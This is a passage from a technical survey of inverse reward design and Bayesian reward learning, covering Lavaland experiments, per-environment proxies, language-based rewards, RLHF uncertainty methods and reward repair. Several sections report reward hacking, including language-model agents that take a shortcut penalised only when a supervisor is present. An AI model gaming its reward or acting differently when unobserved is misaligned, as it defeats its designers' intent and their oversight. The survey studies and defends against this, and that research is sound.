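Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in 2017 in Lavaland, a family of small grid maps in which a robot moves north, south, east or west towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot planned with the proxy as written. Each of the others used one of the two approximations to compute a posterior, then planned for the worst reward function in a sample from it. The researchers measured how often each robot entered a lava cell.

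In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. The proxy traded off a short route against time on grass. Since no training map contained lava, every lava weight fitted the proxy equally well, and the cautious robot went around the lava.

The second condition tested reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. If the proxy relied on the sensor that read lava as the target, a robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design can work out that moving the weights from one sensor to the other would have changed nothing in training. It can't tell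 which sensor the operator meant to rely on, so a cautious plan leads to a target that both sensors recognise.

The remaining conditions were more realistic because the robot had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its hidden terrain type. The designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned the points to those labels.

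Inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that entered lava in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every robot. Each lava cell received one of the three familiar labels, so there was a good chance that at least one was labelled "target" and attracted the robot that took the proxy literally. The inference was also harder because the robot's candidate rewards were linear in the 50 numbers, while the training behaviour came from plans over labelled terrain, and labelling is not linear. The robot had to find linear rewards that reproduced this behaviour, which was considerably easier with raw observations, and also work out how uncertain to be about them.

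These results are early, and the experiment has several limitations. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions, and no person wrote the rest either. They also chose their planning method after comparing several on those same two conditions. They scored the robot only on avoiding lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score.

The results also depend on the cautious planner, because a robot with a posterior over reward functions can still plan a path through lava. In a small grid with one tile of unknown reward, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the plan with the highest average reward crossed the tile, while a plan that penalised uncertainty went round it.

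A cautious agent performs poorly when its posterior stays broad. A single proxy often leaves the posterior broad because it shows only which behaviour the operator considers best in training. In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, an agent using plain inverse reward design remained too uncertain to do well in new environments, which is why they had the agent ask further questions.

### One reward function for each environment

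An operator can also provide more evidence by writing several reward functions. Designers normally want one function that works in all their training environments, and this is tedious, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the operator write a separate proxy for each environment. The robot assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and on its own environment, so it can multiply the likelihoods:

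$$P(w \mid \text{all } N \text{ proxies}) \propto P(w)\, L_1(w)\, L_2(w) \cdots L_N(w).$$

Here $L_i(w)$ is the probability that she would write her $i$-th proxy for the $i$-th environment if $w$ were the true weights.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator sees a second map, which includes the lava field, and writes a proxy that leads the robot round the lava. Crossing is worth 10 points under A and C and −20 under B, and going round is worth 6 under all three. If she again had two proxies to choose from, the one she wrote has a likelihood of 0.018 under A and C and almost exactly 1 under B. Updating the earlier posterior with these likelihoods raises the probability of B to about 98%, without her having to find a single set of weights that works on both maps.

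In the first user study, 30 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk adjusted sliders to set the reward weights for five grid maps, once with a separate function for each map and once with a single function for all five. The researchers chose the true reward themselves so that they could measure regret, and showed participants the route it produced. They then measured regret on 100 new maps. Writing separate functions took less time and led to lower regret, and participants gave it an average rating of 5.49 for ease and speed, compared with 2.35 for writing a single function. A second study, in which 60 people set rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table, had the same outcome. Across the two studies, writing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for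 ease of use.

As part of the comparison, the researchers also tested inverse reward design directly on proxies that people wrote. They treated the single function that each participant had written for all the maps as evidence instead of as the objective. In the grid study, this reduced regret on the new maps, although separate functions still did better. The robot planned with the average of the posterior in this test, so the improvement didn't come from caution.

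In further experiments on a wider range of grid-map problems, the advantage of writing a separate reward function for each map shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five on every map, each separate function was as hard to write as a single function for all the maps. The saving in time was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

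When many different weights produce the right route on a map, the operator finishes quickly, but the robot learns little about her true reward. Maps on which few weights worked took longer and led to lower regret.

The main weakness of these studies is that participants copied a route someone else had chosen. An operator who has to decide for herself what good behaviour looks like may be slower and less consistent. Ratner and colleagues left this case to future work.

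### Proxies that contradict each other

Multiplying likelihoods works well if the response model is right. If it is wrong, two proxies can conflict, and the result may be misleadingly precise. Suppose the delivery robot's operator writes one proxy that leads to the dirt path and later another, for the same map, that leads to the grass shortcut. Perhaps she changed her mind, or a colleague wrote the second one. With $\beta = 5$, the product of the two likelihoods is about 0.0000003 under A and B and 0.007 under C. Every candidate explains the pair badly, but after rescaling, the robot assigns C a probability above 99.9%. This is because choosing the wrong route loses only 1 point under C, so the mistake is more probable under C than under A or B.

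Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that an agent should become less certain of the reward function when two methods of learning it disagree. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. One method may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, and another that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong despite its high confidence.

Their alternative, multitask inverse reward design, works with behaviour instead of weights. It draws a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of trajectories, 30% from an agent that optimises the first reward function and 70% from one that optimises the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward function to the mixture. Repeating this with new proportions yields a distribution over reward functions. They prove that an agent that follows any of these functions does no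 worse, by the true reward, than it would by following the worse of the two originals. (The proof assumes a slightly noisy planner.)

This guarantee is weak when each original is wrong about a different feature, because following either one may turn out badly. They also tried a variant for that case, which first builds new reward functions by taking each feature's weight from one original or the other, so that some of them combine the correct weights. In a toy kitchen example, the agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One reward function strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. Under the basic method, a planner that keeps its options open should make dough, which can become either cake or toast. The variant also includes a reward function under which pasta is best, so the planner should leave the flour alone,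 since it can still become any of the three. Which method is better depends on how likely it is that the operator wanted neither cake nor toast, and that can't be worked out from the two reward functions.

### Later tests

A designer can write a proxy for a map with lava only if she thinks of lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot look for environments the designer has missed. After she writes a proxy, the robot updates its posterior and searches a large collection of possible environments for the one in which a new proxy would give it the most information about the true reward. The designer revises the function for that environment, and the cycle repeats. If she adds a feature, the robot recomputes the posterior from all her earlier proxies, with a weight for the new feature included.

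They tested this on a simplified driving task, in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. With simulated designers, planning with the average of the posterior led to less regret than following the latest proxy. In a study with 14 robotics experts, environments the robot proposed led to reward functions with fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than environments picked at random or for their apparent difficulty. Some of the most useful environments the robot proposed looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the current reward function made the car crash.

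The method takes a lot of computation, because in each round the robot solves a planning problem for every particle in every environment it considers. It also relies on the collection of environments resembling the world where the car will drive, so a robot whose collection has no lava will never propose a map with lava.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, has the agent keep learning after deployment. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches and asks its operator about each batch, so it can learn about features that were absent from training. In his gridworld tests, this was more accurate and efficient than the earlier methods. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, use real demonstrations instead of a proxy reward function. Their simulated ground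 robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios. The robot settles on one cautious reward function at the end of training, so planning takes less computation than if it compared many reward functions while driving.

### Proxies in words

People who couldn't write a reward function can still describe what they want, and an agent can interpret their words by the same reasoning. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, consider an expert who teaches a beginner to gather mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red one, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth −2. They assume that she says whatever will earn the beginner the most reward. If she is thinking only of the patch in front of them, and the best mushroom there has spots, she may exaggerate and say that spots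 are valuable. Like Alice's proxy, her statement is false in general but works in the setting where she made it.

A listener who understands this can infer more than the words literally mean. In simulations, such a listener did better than a literal one if it knew how many future patches the speaker had in mind. If it assumed she was thinking of many patches when she meant only the present one, it overgeneralised and did worse than the literal listener. Estimating how many patches she had in mind, together with her rewards, reduced this risk. Inverse reward design has a similar weakness, because the agent has to know which environment the operator had in mind when writing the reward function, and this is rarely recorded.

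*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with human participants, found that its speaker model predicted what people said and that the listener recovered their reward functions. It also points out that a speaker can mention things that aren't there, such as a poisonous mushroom that doesn't grow in this patch. An operator could warn a robot about lava in the same way, without building a map that contains it, though she would still have to think of lava. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) combines what a sentence directly conveys about the speaker's preferences with what the action it suggests reveals about them.

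### When a language model writes the reward function

Language models now write many of the reward functions for simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that have a model write reward code, train an agent on it, score the result, and have the model revise the code. The paper abbreviates iterative reward design as "IRD", which elsewhere usually stands for inverse reward design, but the paper doesn't infer a true reward from the written ones. In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button, and the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

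Some policies scored well but behaved badly. Of 67 trained policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. An assistive robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Inverse reward design could use this process's eight proxies, each with a trained agent, as its list of alternatives, so the normalising constant would have only eight terms. But the operator wrote none of these proxies, and many of these systems select one using a benchmark score or another model's rating. The response model would then have to describe how well that score or rating reflects the operator's true reward.

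Agents built on language models also pursue faulty rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models from 2025 on text versions of small grid worlds in which the visible reward leaves out something the designer cares about. In a task with a shortcut that is penalised only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points on the visible reward but 13.39 on the hidden measure. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened such gaps.

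On the maps with lava, however, the models could tell from the letter L alone that a tile was lava. GPT-5-mini walked into it because it was wrong about its own position. For a hazard as familiar as lava, a model's general knowledge could therefore supply a prior that Alice's robot lacked. That knowledge would help much less with preferences that vary from person to person, such as how much Alice would pay to avoid an overnight flight.

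## Learning from the operator's comparisons and demonstrations

An operator has to think of lava before she can write a reward function that deals with it. She often finds it easier to react to something the robot shows her or does. She can say which of two routes she prefers, drive the robot along a route herself, name the right move at a junction, or push the robot away from something. The robot needs a response model for each kind of evidence.

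### One response model for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single model covers most of these cases. They treat whatever the operator does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she tends to choose options that are good by her true reward. The builder has to specify which options she had and what robot behaviour each option stands for, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a push. If option $c$ stands for the trajectory $\xi_c$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, then

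$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{c'}))}.$$

An option that could lead to several trajectories gets their average reward. Inverse reward design uses the same formula, with proxies as the options.

| Evidence | Options she chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown to her | That trajectory |
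| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | That trajectory |
| Named best action | The actions available in one state | That action, then the best behaviour that can follow it |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent to fit the push |
| Written reward function | Every proxy she could have written | What the robot does in training with that proxy |

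Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from a fairly weak assumption. Suppose the robot knows only that the operator's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount $\epsilon$. The distribution that assumes the least beyond this is the exponential one, and a larger $\epsilon$ corresponds to a lower $\beta$. If $\beta$ is extremely high, the formula becomes a hard constraint that the operator's choice must score at least as well as every alternative, and the robot can discard any candidate reward function that violates it.

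In a comparison, the robot knows exactly which options the operator had. In most other cases, such as when the operator writes a proxy reward function, it has to guess what the options were.

### Comparing two trajectories

With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

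The two rewards affect the operator's choice only through their difference. With $\beta = 1$, the operator picks the better route 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher and 98% of the time if it is four points higher.

After reading the operator's proxy, the delivery robot gave A and B probabilities of 0.438 each and gave C 0.124. Suppose it now describes the two deployment routes to her, and she says she prefers the route around the lava to the one across it.

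| | A (dislikes grass) | B (dislikes grass and lava) | C (minds neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of crossing | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| True reward of the way round | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability that she prefers the way round | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| Probability before her answer | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.124 |
| Probability after her answer | 0.018 | 0.977 | 0.005 |

One answer from the operator settles a question that no amount of training on dirt and grass could. The likelihoods are the same as those of the second proxy in the last section, which led the robot around the lava, because in both cases the operator chose between these two routes. But a comparison takes her only a few seconds, and she doesn't have to find any weights.

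If she had given the opposite answer, the robot would have become almost certain that she doesn't mind lava. Under B, crossing is 26 points worse, and the probability of a mistake that large is about one in 200 billion according to the model. People choose the wrong answer by accident more often than that, so the reliability of such an update depends heavily on the response model.

Comparisons also become harder to interpret when the operator sees only short clips. Suppose one clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the target over dirt, and another shows it taking two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will choose at random. But she will almost certainly prefer the first, because the robot in the second has to walk back. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites Knox and colleagues (2022), who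 found that regret predicts people's choices between clips better than total reward does. The steps away have a regret of four points, and the steps forward have none. The two measures agree for complete trajectories that start and end in the same states in a deterministic world.

### Demonstrations, named actions and corrections

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations while keeping a probability distribution over the candidates is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in 2007. Their model treats every step of a demonstration $\mathcal{D}$ as a separate choice:

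$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward expected under candidate $r$ if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The maximum-entropy method from the last section instead treats the whole demonstration as one choice among all trajectories.

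Suppose the operator drives the delivery robot to the edge of the lava field and then turns off to go round it. At the start she could have waited for one step instead. Waiting loses one point under all three candidates, so setting off has a likelihood of 0.73 under each and the robot learns nothing from it. At the edge of the lava, counting rewards from there, going ahead has a Q-value of 10 under A and C and −20 under B, while turning off has a Q-value of 6 under all three. The likelihoods of turning off under A, B and C are again 0.018, 1 and 0.018, so nearly all the information in this demonstration comes from that turn.

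An operator can provide the same information without driving by naming the best action at that junction. The likelihood of her answer is one factor in the product above. She needs to know the world well enough to see where each action leads, since the model assumes she has the best continuation in mind.

Demonstrations usually reveal more than comparisons because they rule out more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. If the operator compares two routes that both reach the goal, her answer can show that she wants the robot to stay off the rug, but not that she wants it to reach the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the routes she could have shown include some that never get there. When the researchers let a simulated robot choose the type of feedback with the highest information gain, it did best by asking for demonstrations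 early and comparisons later, to refine what it had learned.

The hard part of learning from a correction is working out what the person meant by the push. Someone who pushes a robot arm down towards the table probably wants the rest of the movement to be lower too. The usual method moves one point on the arm's planned trajectory by the amount of the push and lets the neighbouring points follow smoothly while both ends stay fixed. The robot then compares this bent trajectory with those that other pushes would have produced. A simpler version compares it only with the original plan, which turns the correction into an ordinary comparison of two trajectories.

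People also provide evidence of what they want without meaning to. If a carpet in a busy room is spotless, the people who live there have probably been walking around it, and a robot that arrives later can infer that it should do the same. Studies show that when people praise or punish a robot, they judge it against what they expected it to do, so Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. They also point out that when an operator can give several kinds of feedback, her choice among them is itself evidence. If she switches the robot off when she could have nudged it, its plan was probably too bad for a nudge to correct.

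### Combining the evidence

If different kinds of evidence are independent given the true reward, the robot can combine them the same way it combines several proxies, by multiplying their likelihoods. Each piece of evidence can have its own rationality parameter, and the order doesn't matter. If the delivery robot had heard the comparison before reading the proxy, it would have ended up with the same probabilities of 0.018, 0.977 and 0.005.

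Treating the operator's answers as independent is a strong assumption. If she gives the same answer to the lava question a second time, the odds in favour of B rise by another factor of 55 and the robot becomes 99.96% sure. That confidence is justified if the two answers could have gone wrong separately. But if both rest on the same misreading of the map, the second adds no information.

### One fitted reward or a distribution

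Most systems that learn from comparisons fit a single reward function rather than keep a distribution over reward functions. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, a neural network assigns a reward to each trajectory or reply, and training adjusts its parameters to fit the collected comparisons as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. The agent then learns to maximise this reward. This method works for very large networks and needs no prior.

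A single reward function can't represent uncertainty about which reward is correct. If the delivery robot has seen only comparisons between routes over dirt and grass, the fitted lava weight depends on the initial weights or on a penalty that keeps the weights small. Such a penalty leaves the lava weight at zero, so the fitted reward equals A. The knowledge state gives A and B the same probability, but the fitted model represents only A.

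The 2017 system that established the method, by Christiano and colleagues, trained several reward networks and asked people about the trajectories on which the networks disagreed most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty and note that choosing queries this way made results worse on some tasks. Training several copies of a large network also takes a lot of computation.

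A reward network has thousands or millions of parameters, so an agent can't compute an exact distribution over them. Three recent methods approximate it with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and each fits it differently.

### A bell curve around the fitted network

Cercola and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which adds uncertainty to a network after ordinary training. Training finds the parameters $\hat\phi$ with the lowest loss. Around that point the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and the method measures how steeply. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat\phi$, then

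$$P(\phi \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi,\, H^{-1}).$$

The bell curve is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because other parameter values fit the data much worse, and wide where the loss is nearly flat.

Suppose the method is applied to a single parameter, the delivery robot's lava weight, with a normal prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the operator again prefers the way round. The most probable lava weight is then about −6.6, and the curvature there implies a standard deviation of 3.7. The approximation gives a probability of only about 1% that the weight is below −15, while the exact posterior gives about 19%. Her answer rules out small penalties but fits any large one equally well, and a curve fitted around the peak can't represent this. The error normally shrinks as answers accumulate, but early on it makes severe dislikes look much less likely than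 they are.

The number of entries in $H$ is the square of the number of parameters, which is far too many for a language model. Cercola and colleagues therefore compute it only for the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their reward model. This treats the parameters in the earlier layers as certain. If those layers don't distinguish lava from red paving, the last layer's uncertainty can't reflect the difference.

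Their system uses the distribution to choose which replies a person should compare. It generates several candidate replies, draws a reward function at random from the distribution, and picks the reply that scores highest under that function. It then picks a second reply to compare with the first. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines whether this choice favors a strong reply ($\alpha = 1$) or one that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain ($\alpha = 0$).

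They first tested this on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem with a long curved valley. The only feedback was which of two points was better. In two dimensions, their method's final error was 44% lower on average than that of a method based on Gaussian processes. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian-process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while theirs completed all 4,000.

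The language-model test used Pythia-70M, a very small model. Guessing would pick the preferred reply in 50% of test pairs. With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted it in 59.7% of pairs at the best setting of $\alpha$, compared with 56.1% for standard training on randomly chosen pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

These gains are modest, and the larger one comes from a single run, in which the standard method did worse with more data than with less. The best setting in that run was $\alpha = 1$, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the rival. The researchers also used another reward model in place of a human annotator, and they measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences, not how a model trained on it behaved.

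### Updating the network after each answer

A Laplace approximation has to be recomputed whenever the network is retrained. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a Kalman filter to avoid this retraining. A Kalman filter tracks something hidden, such as an aircraft's position, from a series of noisy measurements. The paper's method, Preference EKF, treats the network's parameters as the hidden quantity and each answer from the operator as a measurement.

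The filter stores a mean and a covariance matrix. When an answer arrives, it takes four steps:

1. It uses the mean parameters and the Bradley-Terry model to predict the answer.
2. It approximates the prediction as a linear function of the parameters, so that the updated distribution is still Gaussian.
3. It moves the mean in proportion to the difference between the actual and the predicted answer.
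4. It shrinks the covariance in the directions that the answer was informative about.

It can then discard the answer, because everything it keeps is in the mean and the covariance.

With the linear approximation, an answer that contradicts a very confident prediction may change the parameters little, although it would count for a lot under the exact Bradley-Terry model. The prediction is most sensitive to the parameters when the network assigns both answers equal probability. The slope is 0.25 at that point but only about 0.02 at a predicted probability of 98%, and as it approaches zero the filter stops adjusting the parameters. Zhou and Biyik repeat the approximation five times for each answer, which improved their results.

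A covariance matrix for the full network would be too large, so the filter works in a space of 200 dimensions. It assumes that $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where $\theta$ contains all the network's parameters, $\theta_*$ contains those of a starting network, $z$ has 200 entries, and the fixed matrix $A$ maps $z$ to a change in the parameters. To choose the directions in $A$, the method records how the parameters move during a short training run on eight comparisons. Random directions worked about as well when there were enough of them.

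Zhou and Biyik tested Preference EKF on 12 simulated control tasks, which included running, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. A simulated annotator answered 60 questions per task, roughly 5–15% of them wrongly. For each question, the system sampled 100 reward networks from its distribution and chose the pair of clips with the highest information gain. Preference EKF predicted held-out preferences significantly better than an ensemble of networks, a method called dropout, and a Laplace approximation over the whole network. It did about as well as a slow sampling method restricted to the last layer. A run of Preference EKF took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for the sampling method, mainly because those methods reprocessed all the earlier answers at every update. In a smaller test on one task, its predicted probabilities were also the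 closest to the actual frequencies by one of two measures.

The filter helped more than the choice of questions. Asking about the most informative pairs was not significantly better than asking about random ones (p = 0.077). Agents performed about equally well whichever method their rewards came from, so the better reward models didn't lead to better behaviour.

None of the methods did well on real preference labels collected from many people. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. This limitation can also matter when there is only one operator. After training on dirt and grass, the delivery robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of 0 and −30. A single bell curve that matches their mean and spread is centred on −15, a weight that no candidate has.

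### Inferring rewards from Q-values

Like inverse reward design, learning from demonstrations requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, here to find $Q^*$. For years this limited Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to small problems.

Calculating in the other direction is much easier. If the Q-values are known, each reward follows from

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

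where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Take $\gamma = 1$ and suppose that B is true. At the edge of the lava, going ahead has a Q-value of −20. One step later the worst is over, and the best the robot can still collect is 11. The reward for stepping onto the lava must therefore be $-20 - 11 = -31$, which is the 30-point penalty plus one point for the step.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL) builds on this. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, and a list of numbers from which the method calculates the correlation between any two Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state does not change the likelihood of a demonstration, so the demonstrations can determine the differences between Q-values while the values themselves remain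 uncertain.

The formula above then converts the distribution over Q-values into one over rewards. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian approximation from 1961. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior. Fitting an approximate distribution by optimisation is called variational inference.

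The researchers tested QVIRL on 100 random grid worlds, each with five short demonstrations and small enough for a slow sampler to find the correct posterior. The true reward of a state fell inside QVIRL's 90% interval 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method whose intervals are far too narrow because it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, policies based on the average reward scored 70.8 with QVIRL, 75.4 with the sampler and −22.2 with AVRIL.

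QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn directly from screen images. After 20 demonstrations of the video game Pong, it scored 19.7, about the same as a leading method without uncertainty estimates (20.0). In Space Invaders it scored 701, and the other method scored 740.

The system can also choose where the next demonstration should start. In a simulated Moon landing, it began with one demonstration, then requested ten-step segments starting from the states where it expected either to learn the most about the reward or to reduce risk the most. Both rules clearly worked better than choosing states at random.

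Two limitations of QVIRL matter for a robot facing lava. Its policies were noticeably weaker than the sampler's in the worst 10% of cases, even when both planned for those cases, which suggests that it represents unlikely rewards less accurately. It also learns its uncertainty only from states in the data, so the researchers recommend adding states that the expert never visited, for example from the agent's own attempts at the task. If lava appears in neither the original data nor the added states, QVIRL's uncertainty estimate for lava depends on how the network happens to generalise.

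### Repairing a proxy without a distribution

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that combines a written proxy with comparisons and doesn't keep a distribution at all. Preference-Based Reward Repair assumes that the true reward equals the proxy plus a correction,

$$r(s,a,s') = \tilde r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

and trains a neural network to represent $g$. The reasoning is that a faulty proxy may be right about most things, so correcting a few transitions should take fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward function.

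Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. The operator then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. Finally, the method fits $g$ again to all the comparisons so far. It sorts them into pairs that the original proxy ranks as the operator does and pairs that it doesn't, and minimises a loss with three parts:

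$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\tilde r + g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\xi_1)^2 + g(\xi_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\xi_{\text{preferred}})^2\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the correction near zero where the proxy's ranking already matches the operator's. The delivery robot's proxy ranks the dirt path above the grass shortcut, as she does, so those rewards should stay as they are. The proxy also ranks crossing the lava above the way round, but she prefers the way round. The method could fix this by raising the reward for the way round or lowering the reward for crossing. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises changes to the reward for the route she preferred, so the method mostly lowers the reward for crossing. Both extra terms fade as the number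 of agreeing pairs grows.

The preference for lowering rewards exists because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that overrates something. The benchmarks included one such case, a small grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes but can step on a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. An agent that learned its reward from scratch was still standing on one tomato square after 1,800 comparisons, because it had learned that being on such squares was good. An agent given the proxy and the reference policy, but trained with only the ordinary loss, copied the reference policy and never visited the remaining tomatoes. An agent trained with the full method behaved nearly optimally.

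The other three benchmarks were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient, and controlling automated cars where a ramp joins a highway. After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better behaviour than any alternative in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it always outperformed its reference policy. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well, since the reference policy only has to provide a contrast.

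The method needs a proxy that contains some information. With a random network as the proxy, it failed to reach good behaviour in the tomato world. Performance there also fell when the simulated operator became noisier, so that her chance of judging a pair correctly dropped, for example, from 90% to 75%. Each round used 361 comparisons for tomatoes and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. All the answers came from a simulation, and few real operators would answer that many questions.

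The method can also stop improving too early. Suppose the delivery robot could use a footbridge worth 9 points, but the proxy mistakenly rates it at 5, and the reference policy takes a long detour worth 4. Once the robot has learned to avoid the lava, it takes the way round, worth 6. The operator prefers that to the detour, which matches the proxy's ranking, so the robot has no reason to try the bridge. A variant avoids this by comparing the two policies it is most uncertain about, among those that could still be the best. The researchers proved a bound on the variant's total regret, but the variant has to track uncertainty about the reward, which is intractable for complex neural rewards. They left this part out of the benchmark tests.

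The method is simpler to use because it doesn't need a distribution over reward functions. The operator supplies one reward function and no prior, and the method doesn't have to sample or approximate a posterior. It also works with worse proxies than inverse reward design, which assumes that the proxy leads to good behaviour at least in training.

The repaired reward, however, doesn't record which parts the operator has checked. A correction of zero may mean that she agreed with the proxy or that she was never asked. If none of her comparisons involved lava, nothing in the loss determines the correction there. The robot can't recognise this gap, so it can't plan cautiously around it or choose to ask her about it. If the correction happens to stay near zero, the robot drives into the lava, just as it would have with the original proxy.

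## Planning while the reward is still uncertain

A robot that knows it is unsure about lava still has to pick a route. The natural rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the knowledge state. This makes planning easy, but the plan doesn't depend on how uncertain the robot is.

### Planning for the average reward

Let $\psi(i)$ be the probability of candidate $r_i$, and $V^\pi_r$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. Then

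$$\sum_i \psi(i)\,V^\pi_{r_i} = \sum_i \psi(i)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \sum_i \psi(i)\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = V^\pi_{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r(s,a) = \sum_i \psi(i)\,r_i(s,a)$ is the mean reward. The middle step only changes the order of the sums. It is valid because a policy produces the same trajectories whichever candidate is true. The policy that does best on average is therefore the optimal policy for $\bar r$, and Cohn and colleagues point out that finding it is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

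The proof requires that the robot's knowledge of the reward never changes. If the operator is about to answer a question, the robot can take one route after a yes and another after a no. Its trajectory then depends on the true reward, so the middle step of the proof fails.

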